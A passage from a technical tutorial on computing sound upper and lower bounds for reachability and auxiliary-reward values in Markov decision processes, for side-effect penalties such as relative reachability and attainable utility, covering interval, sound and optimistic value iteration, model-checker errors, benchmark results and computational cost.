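| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7200 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| 2 | 0.7848 | 0.8820 | 0.8100 |
| 3 | 0.7906 | 0.8723 | 0.7929 |
| 4 | 0.7911 | 0.8642 | 0.7914 |
| 5 | 0.7912 | 0.8569 | 0.7913 |

The exact value is 0.79120…, so the lower bound is close after three sweeps. The upper bound takes 45 sweeps to come within 0.001 because every lift has a one-in-ten chance of ending in Broken, whose upper entry is still 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 after five sweeps.

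The program can fix this by first searching the transition graph for every state from which the target is unreachable. The reachability from those states is exactly 0, so it can set their upper entries to 0 before the first sweep and leave them there. The upper bound then comes within 0.001 after four sweeps, as the last column shows.

The lower vector L also provides a policy. If L starts at 0 and the program picks the action that maximises the update for L in each state, the resulting policy achieves at least L(x) from every state x. *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon, 2005) states the corresponding result for expected costs, where the pessimistic bound is the upper one.

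Optimistic bounds offer no such guarantee. With Broken set to 0, the first upper sweep gives waiting on the floor a value of 0.9 and lifting a value of 0.81, so waiting looks better, but a robot that only waits never gets the object back on the shelf. In a simulated racetrack with 21,559 states, McMahan and colleagues computed an optimistic bound by letting the agent choose the outcome of each action. The policy based on this bound had an expected cost of 1.3 × 10^10, while the optimal cost was 19.9.

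### What a small change guarantees

Many programs sweep a single vector and stop when the values hardly change. Suppose the last sweep changed no entry by more than δ. By contraction, the next sweep changes no entry by more than γδ, the one after that by no more than γ²δ, and so on. The remaining error is therefore at most

γδ + γ²δ + γ³δ + … = γδ/(1−γ).

This error bound is 9δ at γ = 0.9, 99δ at γ = 0.99 and 249δ at γ = 0.996. A program that stops at δ = 0.001 with γ = 0.996 guarantees an error of at most 0.249, which is almost useless for a reachability value.

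Used correctly, the rule can replace the second vector. In the shelf example, the fifth lower sweep changes the value by 0.0000473, so the exact value exceeds 0.79121 by at most 9 times that amount. This gives an upper bound of 0.7917, much tighter than the 0.8569 from sweeping U without the graph search.

Some stopping rules guarantee a good policy instead of accurate values. Littman and colleagues stop when δ falls below ε(1−γ)/(2γ), which guarantees a policy within ε of optimal. At that point the γδ/(1−γ) rule also bounds the error in the values by ε/2. The rule in the notes *Computational complexity of value interation* uses the span, which is the difference between the largest and smallest change in a sweep, and stops when it is at most ε(1−γ)/γ. The function *mdp_value_iteration_bound_iter* in MDP Toolbox for MATLAB also counts iterations for a span-based rule.

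A small span alone does not guarantee accurate values. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 in every state and γ = 0.9. The first sweep from 0 raises every value to 1, so the span is 0 and the rule stops the iteration. Every policy is optimal here, so the guarantee on the policy holds, but the exact value of each state is 10. Anyone who takes auxiliary values from a software package should check whether it guarantees accurate values or only a near-optimal policy.

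### The MacQueen–Porteus bounds

The largest and smallest changes contain more information than either δ or the span. Start from any vector v, and let m and M be the smallest and largest entries of Tv − v. For an auxiliary reward, adding a constant c to every entry of v adds exactly γc to every entry of Tv. Since v + m ≤ Tv, applying T to both sides gives

Tv + γm ≤ T²v.

Applying T again gives T²v + γ²m ≤ T³v, and so on. Adding up the increases, and doing the same with M, gives the MacQueen–Porteus bounds:

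Tv(x) + γm/(1−γ) ≤ V(x) ≤ Tv(x) + γM/(1−γ).

The width of this interval is γ(M−m)/(1−γ) in every state.

Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards in their experiments at random from [0,1] for each state. Suppose a draw gives 0.9 for Shelf, 0.4 for Floor and 0.7 for Broken, with γ = 0.9. Three sweeps from 0 produce these values:

| | Shelf | Floor | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| After sweep 2 | 1.710 | 1.147 | 1.330 |
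| After sweep 3 | 2.439 | 1.854 | 1.897 |
| Change | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.567 |
| Lower bound | 7.542 | 6.957 | 7.000 |
| Upper bound | 9.000 | 8.416 | 8.458 |
| Exact value | 9 | 8.2527… | 7 |

The smallest change is 0.567, so the lower bounds are the values after sweep 3 plus 9 × 0.567 = 5.103. The upper bounds add 9 × 0.729 = 6.561 instead, so each interval is 1.458 wide. With two vectors, the gap after three sweeps would still be 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

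For auxiliary rewards, sweeping a second vector from 1/(1−γ) is unnecessary. By the rule for adding constants, after k sweeps it equals the lower vector plus γ^k/(1−γ). The MacQueen–Porteus interval needs only one vector and is never wider than the interval between these two.

How fast that interval shrinks depends on the model. If every action leads to either of two states with probability ½, both values change by the same amount from the second sweep on, and the bounds are then exact. Littman and colleagues report Bertsekas's observation that the speed depends on γ and the subdominant eigenvalue of the optimal policy's Markov chain, which measures how slowly the influence of the starting state fades. In the shelf example that influence never fades, because an object that starts broken stays broken and one on the shelf stays there, so the interval shrinks only by a factor of γ per sweep.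 The side-effect measures were designed for models with irreversible damage, where the starting state's influence will often persist in the same way.

For reachability, the rule for adding constants fails at the target, because the target's entry stays at 1 even when a constant is added to v. The bounds still hold if m and M include the target's change, which is 0, and the changes of any states set to 0. If they are left out, the bounds can be wrong. After the first lower sweep for R(Floor;Shelf), Floor has changed by 0.72. If m is computed from Floor alone, then m = 0.72 and the lower bound is 0.72 + 9 × 0.72 = 7.2, although no reachability exceeds 1.

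The formula works for any starting vector, so v can come from a faster method that has no guarantee of its own. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025), for example, develops variants of value iteration with better convergence rates. Applying one ordinary sweep to such a method's output gives sound bounds, apart from rounding errors.

### From state values to Q-values

PENALTY compares actions, so it needs bounds on Q-values. These follow from one more application of the formula for Q, without the maximum:

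r(x,a) + γ Σ_z p(z|x,a) L(z) ≤ Q(x,a) ≤ r(x,a) + γ Σ_z p(z|x,a) U(z).

The width of a Q-value's interval is γ times the average gap between the bounds on the next states' values, so it never exceeds the largest of those gaps. With the bounds from the three sweeps above, Q(Shelf,place) lies between 0.9 + 0.9 × 6.957 and 0.9 + 0.9 × 8.416, or between 7.161 and 8.475. Q(Shelf,wait) lies between 7.687 and 9.

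An upper bound on V(x) is also an upper bound on every Q(x,a), because no action can do better than the best one, but a lower bound on V(x) is guaranteed to be a lower bound on Q(x,a) only if a is optimal. Here V(Shelf) is at least 7.542, but the lower bound on Q(Shelf,place) is only 7.161.

### Updating only some of the states

A full sweep computes all new entries from the old vector. With in-place updates, the program overwrites each entry immediately, so later updates in the same sweep can use the new value. The monotonicity argument applies to each entry separately, so both vectors remain sound in any update order, even if the program skips some states for a long time. Once the program has updated every state at least once, the largest gap is at most γ times its earlier size.

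The order of updates can greatly affect the number of sweeps needed. In a corridor of 21 squares with the target at one end and no uncertainty, the lower vector needs 20 full sweeps from 0 before the far end is correct, because information moves one square per sweep. In-place updates that start next to the target and work outwards need only one sweep. The upper vector takes 20 sweeps either way, because the values of squares farther out are still too high when the program reaches them.

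The MacQueen–Porteus formula requires all changes to be computed from the same old vector. After in-place updates, the program should therefore do one full sweep using only the old values before applying the formula.

Bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, concentrates the updates on states that matter from one given start. It keeps both bounds and runs simulated trials through the model. Adapted to maximising reachability or reward, a trial works as follows:

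1. Begin at the start state and update both of its bounds.
2. Choose the action that looks best according to U.
3. Choose the next state z with probability proportional to p(z|x,a) × (U(z) − L(z)), and update its bounds. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average gap over the possible next states is a small fraction of the gap at the start. McMahan and colleagues used fractions between a tenth and a hundredth.
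4. Go back along the visited states in reverse order and update each of them again.

The program repeats such trials until the gap at the start state is below the tolerance. In the shelf example, suppose the start state is Floor, the target is Shelf, and Broken has not been set to 0. After the first update, Floor has bounds 0.72 and 0.9, and Broken still has bounds 0 and 1. If the trial lifts the object, the weights are 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 for Floor and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for Broken. Shelf has weight 0 because its value is already known, so the trial never goes there. The trial goes to Broken with probability 0.85, although a lift breaks the object only one time in ten.

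McMahan and colleagues tested BRTDP on undiscounted cost problems. On a racetrack with 21,559 states and a 1% chance of a random acceleration at each step, BRTDP visited 28% of the states before it had bounded the cost from the start state to within 0.1. Only 10% of the states had bounds that tight. Two competing algorithms, HDP and LRTDP, visited every state. On a gridworld with 6,834 states and similar noise, BRTDP was 6.4 times as fast as HDP when both started from good initial values.

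Undiscounted costs have no obvious finite upper bound, so McMahan and colleagues needed a separate algorithm to find a good one. Discounted reachability is at most 1, so the search can start with 1 as the upper bound. Discounting also limits how far the search has to go, because a gap of 1 between the bounds at a state n steps away adds at most γ_r^n to the gap at the start state. With a tolerance of 0.001 and γ_r = 0.9, states more than 66 steps away can keep their initial bounds. At γ_r = 0.996 the distance is 1,724 steps, and many models have no states that far away.

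BRTDP suits computing a single penalty, which needs the reachability of each target from only two states, the agent's state and the baseline state. If the designer wants the penalty of every action in every state, full sweeps are usually simpler. Ashok and colleagues point out that BRTDP performs poorly when the paths to the target are improbable or the agent has many choices, and they combine it with tree search to reach such targets sooner. Sanner, Goetschalckx and colleagues use the two bounds to estimate the value of further information about a state. Such changes affect speed, but the bounds remain sound as long as every update uses the Bellman operator.

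### Why Q-learning gives no bound

The convergence proof of Turner and colleagues does not bound the error after finitely many episodes. It also requires learning rates whose squares have a finite sum and exploration that goes to zero in the limit, but their runs used a constant learning rate and still took random actions with probability 0.2 in the last 2,000 episodes.

Krakovna and colleagues updated attainable utility differently, keeping the larger of the old value and the value computed from an observed transition. In the shelf example with the indicator reward for Shelf, once Shelf has a value of 10, a single successful lift would raise the estimate for Floor to 9. The exact value is 7.912, but later breakages would not lower the estimate.

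Sampling can produce confidence intervals, which contain the exact value with a stated probability. This is a weaker guarantee than that of a sound bound, which holds in every run. *UVIP* (2021) describes a model-free procedure that estimates upper bounds on optimal values and uses them to build confidence intervals.

Learned values are still useful as a starting vector when the model is explicit. If the estimates are 10 for Shelf, 9 for Floor and 0 for Broken, one full sweep changes Floor to 8.1 and leaves the others unchanged, so m = −0.9 and M = 0. The MacQueen–Porteus bounds for Floor are then 0 and 8.1, which rule out the estimate of 9. After three sweeps, the bounds are 7.775 and 7.914.

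### Common mistakes

An upper vector that starts too low can produce a narrow interval that misses the exact value. Suppose a program computes the indicator reward for Shelf at γ = 0.9 but starts the upper vector at 1, as for reachability. The two vectors still approach each other, and after 66 sweeps the interval for Shelf runs from 9.9904 to 9.9915, but the exact value is 10. If the first sweep raises any entry of the upper vector, the starting vector may be too low. In this example, the entry for Shelf rises from 1 to 1.9. If a full sweep raises no entry, the vector is a sound upper bound. For rewards outside [0,1], the lower and upper vectors start at the smallest and largest reward, each divided by 1−γ.

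Stopping on δ alone is most dangerous for targets that take a long time to reach. Suppose the agent's best policy reaches the target with probability 0.001 at each step, and γ_r = 0.996. The first sweep raises the value from 0 to 0.000996. A program with a threshold of 0.001 stops there and reports a reachability of about 0.001, but the exact value is 0.199.

Crediting the target on every arrival, not just the first, gives Floor the 2.75 from the tilted shelf instead of 0.791. A result above 1 shows that there is a mistake, but if the target is hard to reach, the inflated value may stay below 1 and look plausible. The upper bound is then too loose, and the lower bound may be false.

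## Bounding undiscounted reachability

At γ_r = 1, R(x;y) is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x, and the update loses its discount factor:

(Tv)(y) = 1, and (Tv)(x) = max_a Σ_z p(z|x,a) v(z) for x ≠ y.

T is still monotone, so sweeping a lower and an upper vector gives sound bounds at every stage. But T is no longer a contraction, so a sweep may shrink the gap between the bounds very slowly or not at all. As a result, programs that sweep only from below often stop far from the true value, and those that also sweep from above may never finish.

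### Stopping too early from below

With discounting, if the last iteration changes the values by at most δ, the error is at most γδ/(1−γ). At γ = 1 this expression is infinite, so a small change does not bound the error. Many programs still stop when the change is small, including widely used model checkers, which compute the probability that a model satisfies some property. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, by Baier, Klein and colleagues, credits Haddad and Monmege with first showing how large the error can be. On a model with 41 states and a true probability of 0.5, the model checkers PRISM and MRMC returned about 0.1943 and 0, respectively.

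*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives an example with only five states, where the true probability is 0.75. With a stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, PRISM and a third model checker, Storm, returned 0.7248. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497.

The following chain reproduces these numbers:

| From | Next state |
|---|---|
| A | B (0.01) or A (0.99) |
| B | C (0.01) or A (0.99) |
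| C | target (0.3), dead end (0.1) or A (0.6) |

Most runs return to A many times before their outcome is decided. Each sweep therefore removes only about 1/25,000 of the remaining error, so the error is about 25,000 times the latest change. When the change drops below 10⁻⁶, after some 86,000 sweeps, the value is still 0.025 too low. In a discounted problem, γ limits the ratio of the error to the latest change, but here that ratio depends on the whole model and can't be bounded from the latest change alone.

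The error can also lead to a suboptimal policy. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues) extends Haddad and Monmege's example with a choice of actions. Two chains of n states lead away from a start state, one ending at the target and the other at a dead end. In every state the agent can step or jump. A step from the start enters either chain with equal probability. A step within a chain moves the agent forward with probability ½ and otherwise sends it back to the start. A jump ends the run at the target or the dead end with equal probability.

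The best policy jumps only in the last state before the dead end and reaches the target with probability 2/3. But jumping immediately gives every state a value of 0.5, while the advantage of stepping spreads back one state per sweep and halves each time. For n = 20, this advantage is only about a millionth when it reaches the start. Storm and the Modest Toolset's model checker, mcsta, both stopped at 0.500.

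All these outputs are still sound lower bounds, apart from rounding, but it is a mistake to treat them as close approximations. In relative reachability, underestimating reachability from the baseline state makes the loss look too small.

### Getting stuck from above

An upper vector would reveal the error, but only if it comes down. In the shelf world it doesn't. Take R(Floor;Shelf), with the entry for Broken already set to 0:

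(Tv)(Floor) = max(v(Floor), 0.8 + 0.1 v(Floor)).

The first term is the value of waiting and the second is the value of lifting. If v(Floor) = 1, waiting gives 1 and lifting gives only 0.9, so the upper value stays at 1 after every sweep. The lower values 0.8, 0.88, 0.888 and so on approach the true value, 8/9.

Without discounting, every number from 8/9 to 1 satisfies the Bellman equation for Floor, and the reachability is the smallest of them. After three sweeps, the bounds on R(Floor;Shelf) are 0.888 and 1, so the loss of Shelf from "place" lies between 0 and 0.112. More sweeps will never show that there is any loss, because 1 is also a solution and the upper bound stays there.

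The difficulty partly remains when the discount factor is just below 1. At γ_r = 0.999, waiting multiplies the upper value by 0.999 per sweep, so the upper value takes about 120 sweeps to come down to the true value. Lifting alone would bring it close in three or four sweeps.

The program solves the problem at γ_r = 1 by simplifying the model before iterating. It finds all states with reachability 0 or 1 and merges each group of states in which the agent can stay forever. It then sweeps through the simplified model, updating both the lower and upper bounds.

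### What graph search answers exactly

Graph search can determine whether the agent can reach a target at all and whether it can do so with probability 1. Both answers depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

A backward search finds the states that can reach y. It starts with the set {y} and repeatedly adds every state that has an action with a positive probability of leading into the set, until nothing changes. Every state outside the final set has reachability 0 at any discount factor.

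Certainty needs a nested search:

1. Let C be the set of all states.
2. Allow only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in C. Find the states that can reach y through allowed actions.
3. Remove all other states from C. If this removed anything, go back to step 2.

The states that remain in C have undiscounted reachability 1. From each of them, the agent has a path to y that it completes with positive probability. If it fails, it is still in C and can try again, so the probability of failing forever is 0.

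For the target Shelf, the first round removes Broken. In the second round, "lift" is no longer allowed because it can lead to Broken, and "wait" never leaves Floor, so Floor is removed too. Only Shelf is left. For the target Broken, all three states remain because the agent can reach it from every state. For the target Floor, Shelf remains because "place" always works.

Graph search therefore determines eight of the nine reachabilities in the shelf world, and only R(Floor;Shelf) has to be computed numerically. In a deterministic model, graph search determines all of them because every undiscounted reachability is 0 or 1, so the program can compute undiscounted relative reachability exactly by searching and counting.

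The search depends only on which transitions are possible, so it treats a transition with probability 10⁻¹² the same as one with probability ½. If the modeller rounds a probability as small as 10⁻¹² to zero, the search may wrongly report that an outcome is certain.

### Collapsing end components

An end component is a set of states, with chosen actions, in which the agent can stay forever and travel from any state to any other. The smallest kind has one state and one action, such as Floor with "wait".

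Deleting actions like "wait" that leave the state unchanged is enough for the shelf world but not in general. Suppose the robot can also push the object from the open floor to a spot under a table and back, without any risk. Under the table, a lift succeeds half the time and otherwise breaks the object. With "wait" deleted, the updates are

(Tv)(Open) = max(v(Table), 0.8 + 0.1 v(Open)),

(Tv)(Table) = max(v(Open), 0.5).

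If both values start at 1, they stay there, because each state takes its value from the other.

To find all the end components, the program works on the transition graph:

1. Split the graph into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states that can all reach one another.
2. Delete every action that might lead out of its group, and every state with no actions left.
3. Repeat both steps until there is nothing more to delete. The remaining groups are the maximal end components, those not contained in a larger one.

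It then goes back to the original model and replaces each maximal end component with a single state. This state keeps the original actions that might leave the component and loses those that cannot. Here Open and Table become one state with two ways of lifting:

v = max(0.8 + 0.1v, 0.5).

The only solution is 8/9, and it is the correct reachability for both original states.

The merger doesn't change any undiscounted reachability, because the agent can travel to any state in the component with probability 1 before leaving, and delay doesn't reduce the value. When γ_r is below 1, travel time matters and the states can have different values, so this step isn't valid in a discounted computation.

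After the collapse, every policy has probability 1 of eventually reaching either the target or a state with reachability 0. Quatmann and Katoen call such a model contracting. Its Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and both vectors converge to it.

Side-effect measures need this step more than most applications do. They require a do-nothing action, so every state that doesn't change by itself is an end component. If the agent can move back and forth between positions without risk, those positions together form a larger end component.

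### Interval iteration

Interval iteration is the two-vector method applied to the simplified model. Haddad and Monmege proposed it for undiscounted reachability. The entry for a state that graph search has settled stays at 0 or 1, and all others start at 0 in the lower vector and at 1 in the upper. For R(Floor;Shelf), with "wait" removed, the update is v = 0.8 + 0.1v:

| Sweep | Lower bound | Upper bound |
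|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.8888 | 0.8889 |

Tools usually stop when the gap between the lower and upper bounds is below 2ε and return the midpoint, which is then within ε of the true value. The midpoint is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound, so anyone who needs bounds needs the two endpoints instead.

The gap after k sweeps is at most the highest probability, over all policies, that a run is still undecided after k steps. For Floor this probability is 0.1^k, so a few sweeps are enough. In the chain from A to C, the probability falls by only 0.004% per step. Quatmann and Katoen report that PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 iterations to bound the result to within 10⁻⁶. Interval iteration is slow in models like this, where runs take a long time to end.

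Baier and colleagues speed it up by solving one strongly connected component at a time, starting with those from which no other component is reachable. The values in a component depend only on that component and the ones the agent can enter from it, so this order avoids sweeping over states while their successors' values are still far from converged. To keep the result sound, the program has to carry over both the lower and the upper bound from each finished component.

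### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen noticed that the sweeps contain more information than interval iteration uses. Their method, sound value iteration, keeps track of two probabilities for each undecided state x:

- a_k(x), the probability of reaching the target within k steps;
- b_k(x), the probability of still being undecided after k steps, having reached neither the target nor a state with reachability 0.

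Suppose first that the policy is fixed. A run either reaches the target within k steps, or is still undecided and may reach it later, or has already failed. If no undecided state has a reachability above u, then

R(x) ≤ a_k(x) + b_k(x) × u.

The remaining step is to find u. Let M be the largest reachability of any undecided state. At the state that attains M, the inequality with u = M gives M ≤ a_k + b_k M, so M ≤ a_k/(1−b_k). Since that state is unknown, the program takes the largest ratio a_k(x)/(1−b_k(x)) over all undecided states. The smallest ratio similarly gives a lower bound.

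The ratio is the share of the runs decided within k steps that ended at the target. Three sweeps on the chain give the following numbers.

| State | a_3 | b_3 | a_3/(1−b_3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00003 | 0.99996 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The smallest and largest ratios are equal, so the reachability is exactly 0.75. This takes three sweeps instead of about 300,000, even though a run from A is still undecided after three steps with probability 0.99996. R(Floor;Shelf) needs only one sweep, because a_1 = 0.8 and b_1 = 0.1 give 0.8/0.9 = 8/9.

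Sound value iteration does unusually well on the chain because all three undecided states have the same reachability. In a model where some undecided states are almost certain to reach the target and others are almost certain to fail, the ratios stay far apart, and the bounds for x tighten only as b_k(x) falls. For a fixed policy and the same initial bounds, sound value iteration never needs more iterations than interval iteration, but in such models it may need almost as many.

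When the agent has a choice, the ratios alone are not safe. In another of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, action α cannot reach the target in one step and leaves the run undecided with probability 0.8. Action β reaches the target with probability 0.3 and returns to the same state with probability 0.4. Repeating β is best and succeeds with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

While the upper bound u is 1, however, α looks better because 0.8 is more than 0.3 + 0.4. After two sweeps with α, the largest ratio is 0.29, which is below the true value of 0.5. This ratio is a correct bound for the policy followed so far, but a better policy exists.

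The algorithm therefore also computes the point where its choice of action would change. Here 0.8u exceeds 0.3 + 0.4u only if u is above 0.75, so the algorithm first lowers the upper bound only to 0.75. Below that point β becomes the better choice, and the bound can then move towards 0.5.

Sound value iteration needs the same preprocessing as interval iteration. If "wait" were still available on the floor, the program would choose it in every sweep, because it keeps the run undecided with probability 1. Then b_k would stay at 1 and the ratio would never be defined.

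### Optimistic value iteration

Ordinary value iteration often gets close to the right answer but cannot prove it. Optimistic value iteration, introduced by Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, adds the proof afterwards:

1. Sweep the lower vector L from 0 until the changes are small.
2. Guess an upper vector U by adding ε to every undecided entry of L, but never going above 1.
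3. Sweep U once. If no entry rises, U is a sound upper bound.
4. If all entries rise, or an entry of U falls below the matching entry of L, discard the guess, lower the stopping threshold and return to step 1. If some entries rise and others fall, keep sweeping both vectors and checking.

The check in step 3 works because T is monotone. The lower sweeps start at 0, which is at most U. If v ≤ U and TU ≤ U, then Tv ≤ TU ≤ U, so every lower sweep is at most U. These sweeps converge to the reachability, so it is also at most U.

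After three lower sweeps, the value for Floor is 0.888. With ε = 0.001, the guess is 0.889. A sweep lowers it to 0.8 + 0.0889 = 0.8889, so the guess is sound. With ε = 0.0005, the guess would be 0.8885. A sweep would raise it to 0.88885, so the program would have to continue from below.

The proof doesn't assume that the Bellman equation has only one solution, so a successful check is valid even if the model still has end components. Hartmanns and Kaminski therefore say the method doesn't need to collapse them for maximal probabilities. The bounds may be loose, though. In their worked example, two states in an end component keep an upper bound of 0.45 when the true value is 0.4.

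Skipping the collapse is a bad idea for side-effect measures. If every state has a "wait" action that changes nothing, no upper value can fall, because waiting preserves it. The guess 0.889 for Floor then stays at 0.889. This satisfies the condition in step 3, but the pseudocode in the paper abandons a guess when no entry falls, so if followed literally, it would reject every guess on this model and never stop.

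An optional shortcut in the paper, which reuses a rejected guess as a new lower bound, is also unsafe here. Hartmanns and Kaminski allow it only when the Bellman equation has a single solution. With "wait" still in the model, the shortcut could turn 0.889 into a false lower bound.

Later experiments by Hartmanns and colleagues confirmed that mcsta's optimistic value iteration can fail to finish on models with end components. On several benchmarks, it finished only after collapsing them. Even then, the method is not guaranteed to terminate, because a guess can lie above the true values without ever passing the check. Hartmanns and Kaminski saw this only in artificial cases, but as a precaution their program abandons a guess when checking it has taken ten times as many sweeps as the preceding lower phase.

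The method is slow when ordinary value iteration is slow, because the program may have to make and discard many guesses. The same check works for an upper vector from any source, so it is also useful for certificates.

### Experimental comparisons

Quatmann and Katoen compared sound value iteration with interval iteration in Storm on 130 combinations of a model and a property, with ε = 10⁻⁶. Sound value iteration was faster on almost all of them, by about 20% on average. When it solved one strongly connected component at a time, it was the fastest of the sound methods and competitive with ordinary value iteration.

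Hartmanns and Kaminski tested mcsta on 47 reachability problems and 47 expected-reward problems from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models. Optimistic value iteration usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration and seldom more than twice as long. In many of the cases with a large overhead, ordinary value iteration had returned a wrong result.

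No sound method was clearly fastest on the reachability problems in total running time, including preprocessing. When all three methods used the same preprocessing and only the iterations were timed, optimistic value iteration was faster than both other methods on all but six problems.

The broadest comparison is the revised guide, which Hartmanns and colleagues published in a journal in 2026. The conference paper it builds on had no models with non-trivial end components. The new edition adds them, in a set of 80 problems, 35 on reachability and 45 on expected rewards. Fifty come from the public collection, 18 are gridworlds, and 12 are models chosen for their end components. Each problem took at least one algorithm more than 5 seconds, and at least one algorithm solved it within 120 seconds. The time limit in the main experiments was 15 minutes.

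Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method overall, but it returned wrong results, which the study defines as results with a relative error above 0.001. The table gives the number of wrong results among the 80 problems, 71 of which had a reference value to compare with.

| Method | Storm | mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
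| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |

The errors of the sound methods in mcsta have been attributed at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. A proof that an algorithm is sound therefore doesn't show that its implementation is correct, and the preprocessing needs as much checking as the iteration.

In Storm, interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 of the 80 problems. No sound method was clearly the fastest. Switching between Storm and mcsta made about as much difference as switching algorithms, so the earlier advantage over interval iteration may have come from inefficient implementations or the choice of benchmarks.

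Preprocessing didn't always save time either. Graph search slowed mcsta's ordinary value iteration on some problems, and looking for end components takes time even in models that have none. The extra time is acceptable for the sound methods, because they may never finish if end components aren't collapsed.

These results concern one property of one model at a time, and more than half of the 80 problems involve computing expected rewards. The gridworlds are closest to the models used for side effects. On a separate set of 200 models from runtime monitoring, the methods based on value iteration did clearly worse than linear programming and policy iteration. Those models contain many transitions back to the initial state, as a world model would if most failures forced the agent to start again.

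Linear programming treats the state values as unknowns and minimises their sum, subject to the condition that no action's expected value exceeds the value of the state in which it is taken. Policy iteration computes the values of one policy, switches to any better actions, and repeats. Both methods give the exact reachability in exact arithmetic, but most implementations use rounded numbers.

On the model with two chains, all nine floating-point linear programming solvers that Hartmanns and colleagues tried gave wrong answers once the chains were long enough. With default settings, the widely used Gurobi was correct only up to n = 18, and the most robust solver, SoPlex, up to n = 34. Tighter tolerances only postponed the failure. Storm's floating-point policy iteration was correct up to n = 20. The guide also proves that policy iteration can end with an error larger than ε even if it evaluates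 every policy to within ε, because a small error can keep it from switching to a better action.

With exact arithmetic, Storm gave the right answer on the same model, but took longer. Exact policy iteration solved 27 of the 80 problems within the time limit when it solved the whole model at once, and up to 50 when it solved one strongly connected component at a time. Rational search, an exact variant of value iteration, solved 25.

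## What all targets and auxiliary rewards cost, and how to compute fewer

The methods so far bound the reachability of one target or the optimal value of one auxiliary reward. Relative reachability treats every state in the model as a target and averages over them, so a program must repeat the computation for each state. Attainable utility needs only one computation for each reward the designer supplies. In a model with 10,000 states, relative reachability can take half an hour, while attainable utility takes a few seconds.

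### One computation per target

A computation for target y gives R(x;y) for every starting state x, because each sweep updates all states. This fills one column of the shelf world's reachability table. The penalty compares two rows, one for the agent's state and one for the baseline state, and every column contributes one number to each row. Computing even a single penalty therefore requires solving all the columns.

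The columns can't share a computation because each update takes a maximum over actions, and the best action depends on the target. For example, with the object on the shelf, the best action is "place" if the target is Floor and "drop" if the target is Broken.

Take a model with 10,000 states, five actions in each state and three possible outcomes per action, which makes 150,000 transitions. A sweep multiplies each transition's probability by the value of the next state, so count it as 150,000 operations. By the γ^k rule, getting from a gap of g₀ to a gap of g takes at most ln(g₀/g)/ln(1/γ) sweeps, rounded up, so one bound costs

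(number of targets or rewards) × (number of sweeps) × (number of transitions).

The table gives the cost of reaching a gap of 0.01 in every state.

| γ | Sweeps per target | All 10,000 targets | Sweeps per reward | 30 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | 66 | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| 0.99 | 459 | 6.9 × 10¹¹ | 917 | 4.1 × 10⁹ |
| 0.996 | 1,149 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 2,527 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 6.9 × 10¹² | 11,508 | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ |

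At a billion operations per second and γ = 0.996, computing one bound for all targets takes 29 minutes. Computing one for thirty auxiliary rewards, the default number in Turner and colleagues' work, takes 11 seconds. Allowing a gap of 2.5 for the rewards, or 1% of their range of 250, would require only 1,149 sweeps per reward.

The full table of reachabilities has 10⁸ entries per bound, or 800 megabytes at eight bytes each. To avoid storing it all, the program can solve a column, add that target's loss to a running total for each pair of states being compared, and then discard the column.

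Targets are also easy to distribute over many processors, because no column depends on another. Splitting up a single column may be harder. Littman and colleagues report that solving one MDP is P-complete, so a fast parallel algorithm for it would give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which most researchers consider unlikely.

The time needed to compute reachability for all targets grows with the square of the model's size. Adding one vase that can be intact or broken doubles both the states and the transitions, so it quadruples the total time. Adding ten vases multiplies the time by about a million, which turns 29 minutes into 57 years. The thirty auxiliary rewards would take a little over three hours in that larger model. This growth is why Krakovna and colleagues call exact relative reachability intractable for anything more complex than gridworlds.

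### Deterministic models need one search per source

If actions are deterministic, R(x;y) is γ_r^d, where d is the number of steps on the shortest path from x to y. A breadth-first search from x visits all states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, so it finds d for every target in one pass. Each search fills one row of the table, and a penalty needs only two rows.

A deterministic model with 10,000 states and five actions per state has 50,000 transitions, so the two searches examine at most 100,000 in total. The results are exact apart from rounding. If the penalty catches delayed effects by comparing two runs of doing nothing, the program must search once from each state along both runs.

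In a model with random outcomes, searches from the source still give sound bounds for every target. For the upper bound, suppose the agent could choose the outcome of each action. If the shortest path from x to y then has d steps, no run can arrive sooner, so R(x;y) ≤ γ_r^d. For the lower bound, the agent tries to follow one path, and every departure from it counts as a failure. The reachability is then at least the product of γ_r × p over the path's steps, where p is the probability of the intended outcome. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the largest product for every target in one search.

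For R(Floor;Shelf) at γ_r = 0.9, these bounds are 0.72 and 0.9, and the exact value is 0.791. For R(Shelf;Floor), both bounds are 0.9 because "place" always succeeds. The program can accept every target whose bounds agree or nearly agree and sweep only the others. How much work this saves depends on how many shortest paths rely on risky actions. The bounds give almost no information for Broken as seen from the shelf, where they are 0.09 and 0.9.

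### Can many targets be cheaper than one at a time?

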